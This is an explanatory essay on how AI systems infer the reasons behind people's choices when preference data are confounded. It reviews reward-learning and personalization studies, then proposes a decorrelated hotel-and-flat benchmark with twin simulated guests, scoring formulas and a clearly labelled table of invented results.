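In nearly all the feeding robot's training examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. Either the distance left to travel or how far the spoon had moved towards the back of the head could therefore account for the comparisons. The network learned the second, and the robot pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because movements with high reward in the training data had also tended to be slightly faster. In all three tasks, the network rated the bad behaviour above that of a robot trained on the true reward, so the problem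 was not simply that the learning algorithm had failed to find a good movement.

In another experiment from the same work, the network couldn't observe the food on the spoon, and it learned to reward getting the spoon to the mouth. The robot spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the network could observe everything relevant. A language model is in a similar position when a list of bookings doesn't mention noise. It can't identify quiet as the reason for the user's choices from that list, so it may credit ownership, price or location instead.

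These networks were tiny by present standards, and a large language model may not make the same mistakes, because its training data covers ordinary facts such as what a spoon is for. But those facts serve as a prior, which helps only when the person wants what people usually want.

In 2026, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* reported an experiment with a simulated robot arm that pushes an object. During training, the better movements in one task always had a blue background and the worse ones a grey background. In another task, the colours were the other way round. The researchers then swapped the colours at test time. A network trained only on comparisons between movements chose the better movement 23.3% of the time in the first task and 11.3% in the second. Both figures are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the networks had learned to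 choose by background colour.

The proposed remedy, ReCouPLe, pairs each comparison with a stated reason, which a language model turns into a direction ψ in the space where the network represents movements. The method splits each movement's representation φ into a part that lies along ψ and a remainder:

φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + φ⊥.

Training then pushes the network to account for the choice using the first part rather than φ⊥, which should capture the background colour. With reasons, accuracy after the colour swap was 79.3% and 90.0% for the better of two versions.

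A simpler experiment tested how many reasons the method needs. The robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. Without reasons, accuracy was 98.0% with the training colours and 54.0% after the colours were swapped. Accuracy after the swap was 82.0% with a reason for every comparison and 78.3% with a reason for only a quarter of them. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the methods that couldn't make good use of the reasons, as the choice model predicts, but it raised ReCouPLe's accuracy to 91.3%.

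A program that knew the true reward wrote all these reasons. People's explanations are less reliable. The hotel guest might mention both attributes ("lovely owner, slept well") or give the reason that sounds best. The paper notes that real explanations may be noisy or expensive to collect. Even so, the result with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons is encouraging for assistants, because their users explain their choices only occasionally.

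Another option is to look for comparisons that would reveal the reason for a choice. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* tested this in small grid worlds where a misleading pattern held in 90% of training cases. In one world, the pattern was that the goal was usually in the same place. There, a method that selects the examples expected to be most informative and ranks them all against each other raised the average return from 3.5 to 7.2. The gain was small in a second world, and every method did badly in a third. The statistical evidence for an improvement is modest, and the method can only find informative comparisons if the data contain some.

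### What the data must satisfy

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which preference data support conclusions about causes. They consider many people comparing a chatbot's answers, but the conditions also apply to one person's history. The right-hand column gives examples for the hotel guest.

| Assumption | What it requires | How her history could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice is the one this person makes when offered these options | A colleague made some of the bookings |
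| Unconfoundedness | No hidden factor affects both the options offered and the person's preferences | On work trips she wants quiet, and her employer's booking site lists different hotels |
| Latent sufficiency | The features under consideration include everything that affects the choice | She chose the hotels for their breakfast |
| Latent positivity | Every combination of features has some chance of appearing | She never had the option of a quiet chain hotel |

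"Latent" here refers to underlying features, such as quiet, rather than the exact wording of a listing or an answer. The last condition could not be met for exact wording, since no dataset contains every possible text. Using features lets a model learn from one quiet chain hotel and apply the lesson to another. If two features are perfectly correlated, the condition fails and no method can separate their effects using the choices alone. If they are strongly but not perfectly correlated, separation is possible in principle but may take a lot of data, and a single user's history is usually short.

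Unconfoundedness is easy to overlook. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model may then learn to associate technical answers with specialized questions rather than with the experts who prefer them. They simulated a similar problem with two groups of raters, one judging answers for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, three model designs all scored just under 55% on prompts of the other kind. One design was meant to remove this confusion, and it did help once the groups' prompts overlapped.

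An assistant's history almost never meets these conditions, because the user decides what to ask and the assistant decides what to suggest. If an assistant guesses early on that the guest likes independent hotels and then shows her only quiet independent hotels, every later booking will fit its guess, even if she chose them for the quiet. Assigning items at random, as in part of the Coat data, partly helps, but it doesn't show whether a user wanted a hood or a waterproof lining if most coats with one also have the other.

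Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Data from several settings can sometimes show the reason for a choice when data from a single setting can't. If the guest also travels in a country where the chains are quiet and the independent hotels are noisy, her bookings there may show whether she chooses by noise or by type of hotel, without an experiment.

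### When the user has a theory of her own

Ownership can be her reason for a choice, a coincidence, or a clue she deliberately uses to find a quiet room. *In the Eye of the Beholder* argues that a user's beliefs about causes therefore determine which correlations are spurious.

Its main example is a site that shows each item with a description and a recommendation score. A "believer" thinks the score follows from what the item is like, while a "skeptic" thinks the site first decides what to recommend and then displays whichever attributes support it. Both may make the same choices today, so a single model predicts both equally well. If the site changes how it presents items, however, different features will remain predictive for each type of user, and each may need a separate model.

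In a simulation, ordinary training gave 78.0% accuracy for skeptics and 89.8% for believers under familiar conditions, but only 50.0% and 75.1% when conditions changed. Training a separate model for each group, with a penalty for relying on features that shift between settings, raised accuracy under the new conditions to 75.6% and 85.2%. The believers' model scored only 52.5% on skeptics. The researchers built this property into the data, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

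The argument is persuasive about predicting choices, but an assistant also has to consider whether the user will be happy with the result. Suppose the guest picks independent hotels because she wants quiet and thinks they are quieter, but in this city they are noisier than chains. A model of her choices should predict that she will pick the independent hotel, while an assistant that understood her reason would tell her about the noise.

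### When prediction is enough

For many purposes, the reason for her choice doesn't matter as long as the model keeps recommending hotels she likes. A service that ranks the same sort of hotels for the same sort of trips can use ownership as a stand-in for quiet indefinitely, and it would gain little from knowing which one she cares about. Finding out would also mean asking her a question or showing her a hotel she may dislike.

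The objection depends on the correlation lasting, but the options often change for reasons unrelated to the user. A chain may buy the hotels she likes and keep them quiet. Or she may switch from hotels to flats, where ownership and noise have no particular connection.

An agent's own search can also break the correlation. In a city with 100 independent hotels, 90 might be quiet and the ten cheapest noisy because they are above bars. An agent that thinks she wants an independent hotel filters for those, sorts by price and books the first result. Independent ownership is a 90% reliable sign of quiet in this city, but the agent books one of the noisy hotels. The feeding robot failed in much the same way when it searched for the highest-scoring movement and found one that the training examples hardly covered.

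The risk grows with the agent's freedom to create options, for example by negotiating with a landlord or combining a flat, a neighbourhood and a set of dates that no listing offered together. Before acting, the agent can at least check whether the explanations that fit her history would lead to different choices. If they would all lead to the same choice, it can go ahead without knowing which explanation is true. Otherwise, as with the two flats, it can ask her whether she minds a large rental company more than a busy street.

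## Building and scoring histories that separate a preference from its correlates

A researcher can test whether a model thinks the guest wants quiet or an independent owner by giving it a history in which some hotels have only one of the two, then asking about flats that also have only one. This is a *decorrelated history*, in which some or all of the choices separate the reason from its correlate. The benchmarks described so far don't vary the share of such choices while keeping the rest of the history the same. The hotel test proposed below takes many of its parts from published experiments.

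### Choosing flights for simulated users

The closest precedent is a flight-booking task. In the original version, from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), an assistant infers from a user's requests how much they care about features such as carrier and price, then books from new sets of flights without further instructions. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) changed the task so that the model must infer the preferences from the user's choices alone.

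In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then learns which flight the simulated user chose. There are 624 possible users. For each feature, a user strongly or weakly prefers high or low values, or has no preference. After each round, the model is tested on 100 new sets of flights and is compared with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, which shows how much the choices reveal about the user's preferences.

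After five rounds, the program was right 81% of the time. Eight language models without special training scored between 37% and 58%, where random guessing would give 33%. Human participants scored 47% on a subset of the users. Most of the models barely improved after the first round. Extending the task to 30 rounds didn't help much, and neither did asking the models to reason step by step. The models included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, so the scores are a poor guide to what 2026 models can do.

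The researchers know exactly what each simulated user wants, and the model has no stated preference to look up. But the main task doesn't deliberately correlate features the user cares about with features they don't, so a wrong recommendation doesn't show which feature misled the model.

In-context learning means inferring a task from examples in the prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) examines which rule a model tends to adopt when the examples fit more than one. A confounded booking history is underspecified in the same way, since it fits more than one rule about what the person prefers.

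Some personalization methods also use the word "causal", but for the effect of a user's history on a model's output. *SteerX* (2025) compares the output with and without the history to find which words depend on it, and *NextQuill* (2025) analyses the history's effect on individual words in a similar way. The word "independent" in a recommendation could depend heavily on the guest's bookings even though she chose those hotels because they were quiet.

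### Better hotels that look worse

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, did build deliberately confounded hotel listings, although they used them to train a model and not as one user's history. The model learns from pairs of hotels in which one is better, according to a formula for its value:

u = max(0, 10 − d) + max(0, 10 − p/50) + s + ε.

Here d is the distance in miles from the convention center, p is the nightly price in dollars, and s is 5 for a hotel with at least three stars and −10 for one with fewer. The last term, ε, is a random amount fixed for each hotel. In one pair, the better hotel is 5.7 miles away, costs $101 and has 4.5 stars, so it is worth about 17.3 before the random term. The other is 9 miles away, costs $452 and has 2.5 stars, so it is worth about −8.0.

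Each listing also gives seven details that don't affect the hotel's value, including the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In training, these details match the value 85% of the time, so better hotels usually have newer buildings and larger lobbies. One test reverses this pattern. It uses the same 2,000 pairs as the ordinary test, with the same prices, distances, stars and right answers, and changes only the seven details, so any difference in accuracy between the two tests must come from those details.

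The remedy is to add ties to the training data. A tie pairs a hotel with a copy whose seven details come from another hotel, and each version is preferred half the time. The model learns nothing from a tie if it already rates the two versions equally, so the simplest method from Moya and colleagues picks the ties on which the model most strongly favours one version. With 500 ties chosen this way, a small Llama model scored 92.1% on the reversed test, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random.

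A simpler experiment with a linear model shows why an ordinary test can hide the improvement. Adding 500 ties raised accuracy from 71.0% to 81.1% when the irrelevant features carried no information. On the ordinary test, where those features still predicted the winner as they had in training, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2%.

These results concern what a model learns from thousands of comparisons, and inferring preferences from one guest's bookings may work differently. But the method of changing only the irrelevant details still applies directly, and so does the idea of a tie. If a guest writes that she'd be equally happy with either of two quiet hotels, one independent and one part of a chain, that is good evidence that ownership hardly matters to her.

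### Eight bookings by two guests

The proposed test uses two simulated guests. One wants quiet and doesn't care who owns the hotel, while the other wants an independently owned hotel and doesn't care about noise. Both choose from the same eight pairs of hotels, and the history lists both hotels in each pair, because a choice is hard to interpret without knowing which hotel the guest rejected.

In a confounded pair, the options are a quiet independent hotel and a noisy chain hotel, so both guests book the same one. In a separating pair, the options are a quiet chain hotel and a noisy independent one, so the guests book different hotels. The table shows a history with two separating pairs, the second and the seventh.

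| Booking | Hotel A | Hotel B | Guest who wants quiet | Guest who wants an independent owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet, independent | Noisy, chain | A | A |
| 2 | Noisy, independent | Quiet, chain | B | A |
| 3 | Noisy, chain | Quiet, independent | B | B |
| 4 | Quiet, independent | Noisy, chain | A | A |
| 5 | Noisy, chain | Quiet, independent | B | B |
| 6 | Quiet, independent | Noisy, chain | A | A |
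| 7 | Quiet, chain | Noisy, independent | A | B |
| 8 | Noisy, chain | Quiet, independent | B | B |

The full test has four versions, with zero, one, two and four separating pairs. Each separating pair replaces a confounded one, so every history has eight bookings. If we added separating pairs to the end instead, the history would be longer as well as more informative, and we couldn't tell which change affected the score.

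Twin guests have histories that differ only in which hotel they booked. With no separating pairs, the two histories are identical word for word. If every guest has a twin, a model that always assumes people want quiet will be right about one twin and wrong about the other, so no fixed guess can score above 50%.

The order of a history matters because models may give the latest evidence too much weight. In *CUPID* (2025), which tests preferences that depend on context, models unexpectedly did best when the user's preference had changed. They also did better when the relevant conversations came at the end of the history. The hotel test can reserve positions 2, 4, 5 and 7 for separating pairs. The version with one such pair uses each position equally often, the version with two uses either 2 and 7 or 4 and 5, and the version with four uses them all. The average position is then 4.5 in every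 version. Each guest in the table also books hotel A four times and hotel B four times, so a model's bias toward recent bookings or toward the first hotel listed should not give any version an advantage.

In the basic test, guests always follow their preference, so one separating pair is enough to identify the reason for their choices. In a harder version, they have a 10% chance of booking the other hotel each time. The best possible reader would then be right 50% of the time with no separating pairs, 90% with one or two, and 97% with four. The second pair doesn't raise accuracy because it can contradict the first, in which case the reader has to guess. When the two pairs agree, the reader can be more confident, so a model whose accuracy doesn't improve with the second pair may still be reasoning correctly.

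In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) ran similar checks on the flight task. They tested two versions of Gemma 2, one trained to copy the Bayesian program's recommendations and the other trained on the users' true choices. Changing the order of the first four rounds did not significantly change how often either version agreed with the program. Neither did making one of the five choices random, but making three random lowered agreement for both versions. The CUPID results suggest that models without this training may be more sensitive to order.

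### Asking about flats

After reading the bookings, the model recommends one of three flats. A conflict query offers a quiet flat owned by a large rental company, a noisy one rented directly from its owner, and a noisy one owned by a company. The first flat suits the first guest and the second suits the second guest. The third suits neither guest, so choosing it is a mistake, and neither explanation accounts for it. An agreement query offers one quiet flat rented from its owner and two noisy company flats, so the model should recommend the quiet flat to both guests.

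Switching from hotels to flats prevents the model from copying a past choice. If the question were about hotels, a model could find the most similar earlier pair and recommend the same type of hotel without inferring why the guest had booked it. With flats, it has to infer which attribute to carry over. A model could still match the word "quiet", so half of the questions should describe quiet indirectly, for example by saying the bedroom faces a courtyard.

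MPT, the benchmark in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, suggests that this step will be difficult. It tests whether an assistant can fill in details that a user leaves out of a request. For example, a user who has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car asks for a flight. The correct call to the booking software specifies economy class, even though the history contains no flights. MPT has 4,695 such items and 459 histories, covering five preferences that each affect several kinds of booking.

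The items fall into three groups. In Recall, the required detail appears repeatedly in the history. In Induction, it appears once and is supported by other kinds of booking. In Transfer, it never appears. The table gives average scores (out of 100) for five models on requests with no other context.

| Method | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
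| A-MEM, a memory system that keeps linked notes | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE, the benchmark's own method | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

A-MEM helps when the history contains the relevant detail and hurts when it doesn't. PREFINE writes down a hypothesis about the preference after each session, checks it against the whole record, and revises it if the check fails. In a test with three models, repeated revision without the check lowered the average score from 21.5 to 13.4, while revision with it reached 57.9. The check would not help with a fully confounded history, though, because "she wants independent hotels" would fit every booking even if she chose those hotels for another reason.

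MPT also adds contradictory evidence to 46.9% of its histories, such as an expensive hotel among cheap bookings, but always keeps it in the minority. This makes the preference harder to see but doesn't test one explanation against another. A compact car could reflect a wish to save money or a habit of travelling alone, and solo use is another of MPT's five preferences. To separate the two, a history would need a cheap booking for a large group or an expensive one for a single traveller.

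A model might infer the right preference from the bookings and still recommend the wrong flat, because it misread a listing or failed to apply that preference. The test should therefore include a control history with one added sentence that states the preference, such as "I need quiet, and I don't mind who owns the place." If the model still recommends the wrong flat when given this sentence, the error is not one of inference.

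Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, used this control with simulated household robots. A model sees three demonstrations of how someone does things at home, then plans how to carry out a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a new scene. The benchmark covers 290 preferences. The score is the number of steps that would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn the model's plan into the right one, so lower is better. These are GPT-5.5's results when it read the demonstrations as text:

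| What the model does | Where and how to put things | The order of several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plans directly from the demonstrations | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| Writes down the preference it infers, then plans | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| Plans from the true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 |

The paper concludes that the main obstacle is inferring the preference, not planning. The first column clearly supports this, since the errors almost vanish once the model has the true preference. In the second column, a large error remains even then, so a researcher who saw only the 21.92 would attribute too much of it to poor inference. The results also suggest trying a version of the hotel test in which the model writes down its guess about the guest's preference before it sees the flats.

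### Scoring the recommendations

For each version with k separating pairs, the main score is A_k, the share of conflict queries on which the model picks the flat that fits the guest's reason. A second score, F_k, is the share on which it picks the flat that has only the correlate. On the remaining queries, it picks the flat with neither. If A_k is 60%, F_k helps distinguish whether the other 40% comes entirely from following the correlate or mostly from careless reading.

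The effect of additional evidence is the change in accuracy per separating pair. Between versions with j and k such pairs, it is

(A_k − A_j)/(k − j).

Researchers should report the change at each step as well as the overall change. An ideal reader with no lapses goes from 50% to 100% with the first separating pair.

A fully confounded history needs different scores because the model can't know the right answer. One option is to ask the model for the probability p that the guest wants quiet and compute the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a guest who wants quiet and 0 for her twin. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25, while one that always answers 97% scores about 0.47, which is worse.

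A confident answer can still be reasonable if the model's prior favours one kind of guest, so the prompt should state that the two kinds are equally common. Comparing results with and without that statement would show how strong the prior is.

Measuring a model's uncertainty can add to what its accuracy shows, as it did in experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues. The Gemma model trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with the program on 84% of new items, compared with 69% for the one trained on true choices. When wrong, the model trained on recommendations assigned an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last. The model trained on true choices assigned 48% and 26%, so its errors were less sensible as well as more frequent. Its uncertainty also followed the program's less closely, with a correlation of 0.30 instead of 0.61.

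The other option is to let the model ask the guest one question before it recommends a flat. A question counts only if the answer would distinguish the two explanations. "Would you mind a large rental company if the flat were quiet?" counts, but a question about her budget doesn't. The model should ask often when the history is confounded and rarely when the history contains four separating pairs. Reporting only the rate for confounded histories would reward a model that always asks.

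Asking about particular attributes can be an efficient way to learn what someone wants. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) simulated people choosing mushrooms and found that a method using feedback on individual features learned their preferences from fewer examples than the alternatives. The advantage was greatest when few features mattered, as when someone choosing between two hotels doesn't care about most of their differences.

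### Two models with the same total

The results in this table are invented. Each version of the test has 1,600 agreement queries and 400 conflict queries, half of them for each twin. The first two rows average over the versions with one, two and four separating pairs. The models may ask questions only in a separate run.

| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All queries, correct | 90% | 90% |
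| Agreement queries, correct | 99% | 91% |
| Conflict queries, no separating pairs: fits the reason / only the correlate | 49% / 49% | 48% / 48% |
| Conflict queries, one separating pair | 52% / 46% | 78% / 18% |
| Conflict queries, two separating pairs | 54% / 44% | 86% / 10% |
| Conflict queries, four separating pairs | 56% / 43% | 94% / 4% |
| Asks a useful question, no separating pairs | 3% | 61% |
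| Asks a useful question, four separating pairs | 2% | 8% |

Models A and B would tie at 90% on a leaderboard. Model A scores mainly on agreement queries, which make up four-fifths of the test, and its answers hardly change when separating pairs are added. Model B makes more mistakes on these easier queries but infers the user's reason from the bookings. Its accuracy on conflict queries rises by 30 points with the first separating pair, 8 with the second, and 4 with each of the last two.

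Dividing the conflict queries by what the guest wants would explain model A's 56%. Suppose, with four separating pairs, it chooses correctly for about 97% of guests who want quiet and 15% of those who want an independent owner. It recommends the quiet flat to nearly everybody, so it is relying on a prior about guests and mostly ignoring what this guest did. If the test had included only guests who want quiet, model A would have beaten model B on both kinds of query.

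With 400 conflict queries, the margin of error near 50% is about five points either way, and somewhat larger if several queries share a history. Model A's rise from 49% to 56% is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the bookings, while model B's rise is far too large to be due to chance.

If nearly all the flats on offer were either quiet and rented from the owner or noisy and owned by a company, customers would still be happier with model A. But an agent that searches the whole market needs model B.

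### Keeping the reason out of the wording

A history's wording may reveal the reason, as when PrefEval's assistant calls the user's lunch a great gluten-free choice. The twins limit this problem because they read the same listings. If a listing describes quiet more warmly than ownership, a model may favor quiet, but that will help with one twin and hurt with the other.

Text written after the choice is riskier because it can differ between the twins. If a language model writes the guests' messages, one guest may thank the assistant for a restful stay while the other mentions a charming owner. The safest approach is to use the same message for every booking, such as "I'll take hotel B", and change only the letter. Researchers who want natural conversations can have a language model write them, then hide the bookings and ask another model which attribute the guest cares about. If the second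 model does better than chance, the messages reveal the preference.

The listings should also alternate which attribute comes first. Freedman and Toni (discussed below) show each decision problem with its attributes in two orders and label each option A as often as B.

### Making simulated guests less uniform

When language models simulate people, their answers tend to follow too closely from the descriptions they are given. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this using 14,000 people from the European Social Survey. They described each person to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, asked the models to answer 15 attitude questions as that person, and compared the models' answers with the person's own.

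The descriptions explained 19% of the variation in people's real answers. They produced much more variation in the models' answers, equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models came close to what a typical person with that description would say, but their answers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's. Asking the same question again didn't restore the missing variation, because repeated answers varied only 12% as much as the part of people's answers that the descriptions didn't explain.

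If such a model played the hotel guest, it might interpret "wants quiet" as choosing quiet every time, whatever the price. Inferring the preference would then be easier than with real guests, and a high score would overstate the tested model's ability. Adding more detail to the description is unlikely to fix this, and Suchecki and Florès warn that it may make the answers even more predictable.

A better remedy is to have a program make the choices instead of a language model. The program can give each guest her own weights on quiet, ownership, price and location, then draw her bookings from the choice formula used earlier, with occasional lapses. A language model can then put those bookings into words. Some guests should care about both quiet and ownership, in different proportions. These guests may not choose the same flat every time, so the test should compare the tested model's probability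 for each flat with the probability that the guest would choose it. Data from real travellers would help set realistic weights and lapse rates.

### Checking explanations against choices

Asking the model why the guest booked those hotels isn't a reliable substitute for the conflict queries, because its explanation may not match the attribute that determined its recommendation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested for this mismatch using choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice required a trade-off.

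The model picked an option and named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni used its choices on 400 problems per theme to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, with the same kind of choice formula as for the hotel guest. For a new problem, they multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the options on that attribute. They treated the attribute that most favoured the predicted option as the estimated reason for the choice.

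The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems across four model families, each tested with and without extended reasoning. The attribute the model named matched the estimated reason only 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 36.8% when GPT-5-nano chose software without extended reasoning to 85.2% when GPT-5-mini chose policies with extended reasoning.

The formula may account for some of this disagreement. It gets about a fifth of the choices wrong, and when two attributes contribute almost equally, either is a reasonable answer. The models also rarely named an obviously irrelevant attribute. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models named packaging in only 0.3% of cases. Their explanations are therefore informative, but not reliable enough to replace testing their choices.

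The hotel test can use the same formula to estimate how much weight a model gives quiet and ownership when it recommends flats. Researchers can also change one attribute at a time. If a model's explanation is that the guest wants quiet, but its recommendation switches when only the owner changes, the explanation is incomplete at best. Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini in a similar way, either hiding one attribute or setting it to medium for both options.

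### Real guests and randomized hotels

All of this relies on knowing the guest's reason, which is easy only if she is simulated. Real choices are harder to interpret because their options usually differ in many ways at once, as *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) explains. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wants small classes or a liberal arts education, but the choice also fits a preference for whichever university comes first in the alphabet.

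One approach is to ask users for their reasons. The dataset ThoughtTrace contains 1,000 conversations in which users did this, and *PersonaFactor* (2026) uses it to test whether a model can recover the reason behind a user's last message. *PersonaFactor* instructs its judge not to reward a plausible reason that differs from the user's, which is sensible because most choices have several plausible explanations. However, people may not know why they chose something.

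Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct a model's guesses about the reasons for their choices. A language model first lists possible reasons for choices in some domain and condenses them into a few dimensions, such as a film's emotional depth. After a participant chooses, the system shows what it would infer from that choice, and the participant can remove or change the inferences. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, restricting the model to these dimensions improved its predictions of other choices, and the corrections could improve them further. However, participants can correct only the inferences they are shown, so a reason missing from the list would remain hidden.

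In a conjoint experiment, the researcher invents the options, sets each attribute at random and independently of the others, and observes which options people choose. The researcher therefore doesn't have to ask people for their reasons. Market researchers use these experiments to learn which product features matter to buyers. The Coat dataset randomized only which coats people rated, not the coats' features.

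Suppose a guest makes 40 choices between two invented hotels, and the researcher uses separate coin tosses to decide whether each hotel is quiet and whether it is independent. On average, 20 pairs will contain one quiet hotel and one noisy one, and 20 will contain one independent hotel and one chain hotel. These groups overlap, and about five pairs will offer a choice between a quiet chain hotel and a noisy independent one.

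She picks the quiet hotel in 17 of the first 20 pairs (85%) and the independent hotel in 11 of the other 20 (55%). Because the coin tosses were separate, the quiet hotels were no more likely than the noisy ones to be independent, so a preference about ownership can't explain the 85%. The 55% is less certain because its 95% interval runs from about 34% to 74%, which is consistent with a moderate preference for or against independent hotels.

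Because of this uncertainty, conjoint studies usually combine many people's answers to estimate the average effect of each attribute. A test of preference inference shouldn't be scored against that average, because doing so would reward a model for predicting what most people want. Each person has to make enough choices to estimate their individual preferences.

The proposed test could then work with real people. A participant chooses between the hotels in each of eight pairs, of which zero, one, two or four are separating pairs, and these choices become the history. She then chooses from a larger set of flats with randomized attributes. The model doesn't see these later choices, which serve as the right answers, so nobody has to assume that she wants the same things from a flat as from a hotel. Repeating some of the questions would show how consistent she is. If she picks the same flat only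 85% of the time when a question is repeated, even a model that had inferred her preferences perfectly would get some answers wrong.

Randomizing the attributes can produce combinations that people find hard to believe, such as a silent room above a nightclub. Listings should also include a randomly varied price. Without one, participants may assume that independent hotels cost more, and a dislike of high prices will look like a dislike of independent hotels. People may also choose carelessly when nothing depends on the answer. A researcher with a travel budget could give some participants a night at a real hotel that closely matches one of their choices, so that they have a reason to think about the noise.
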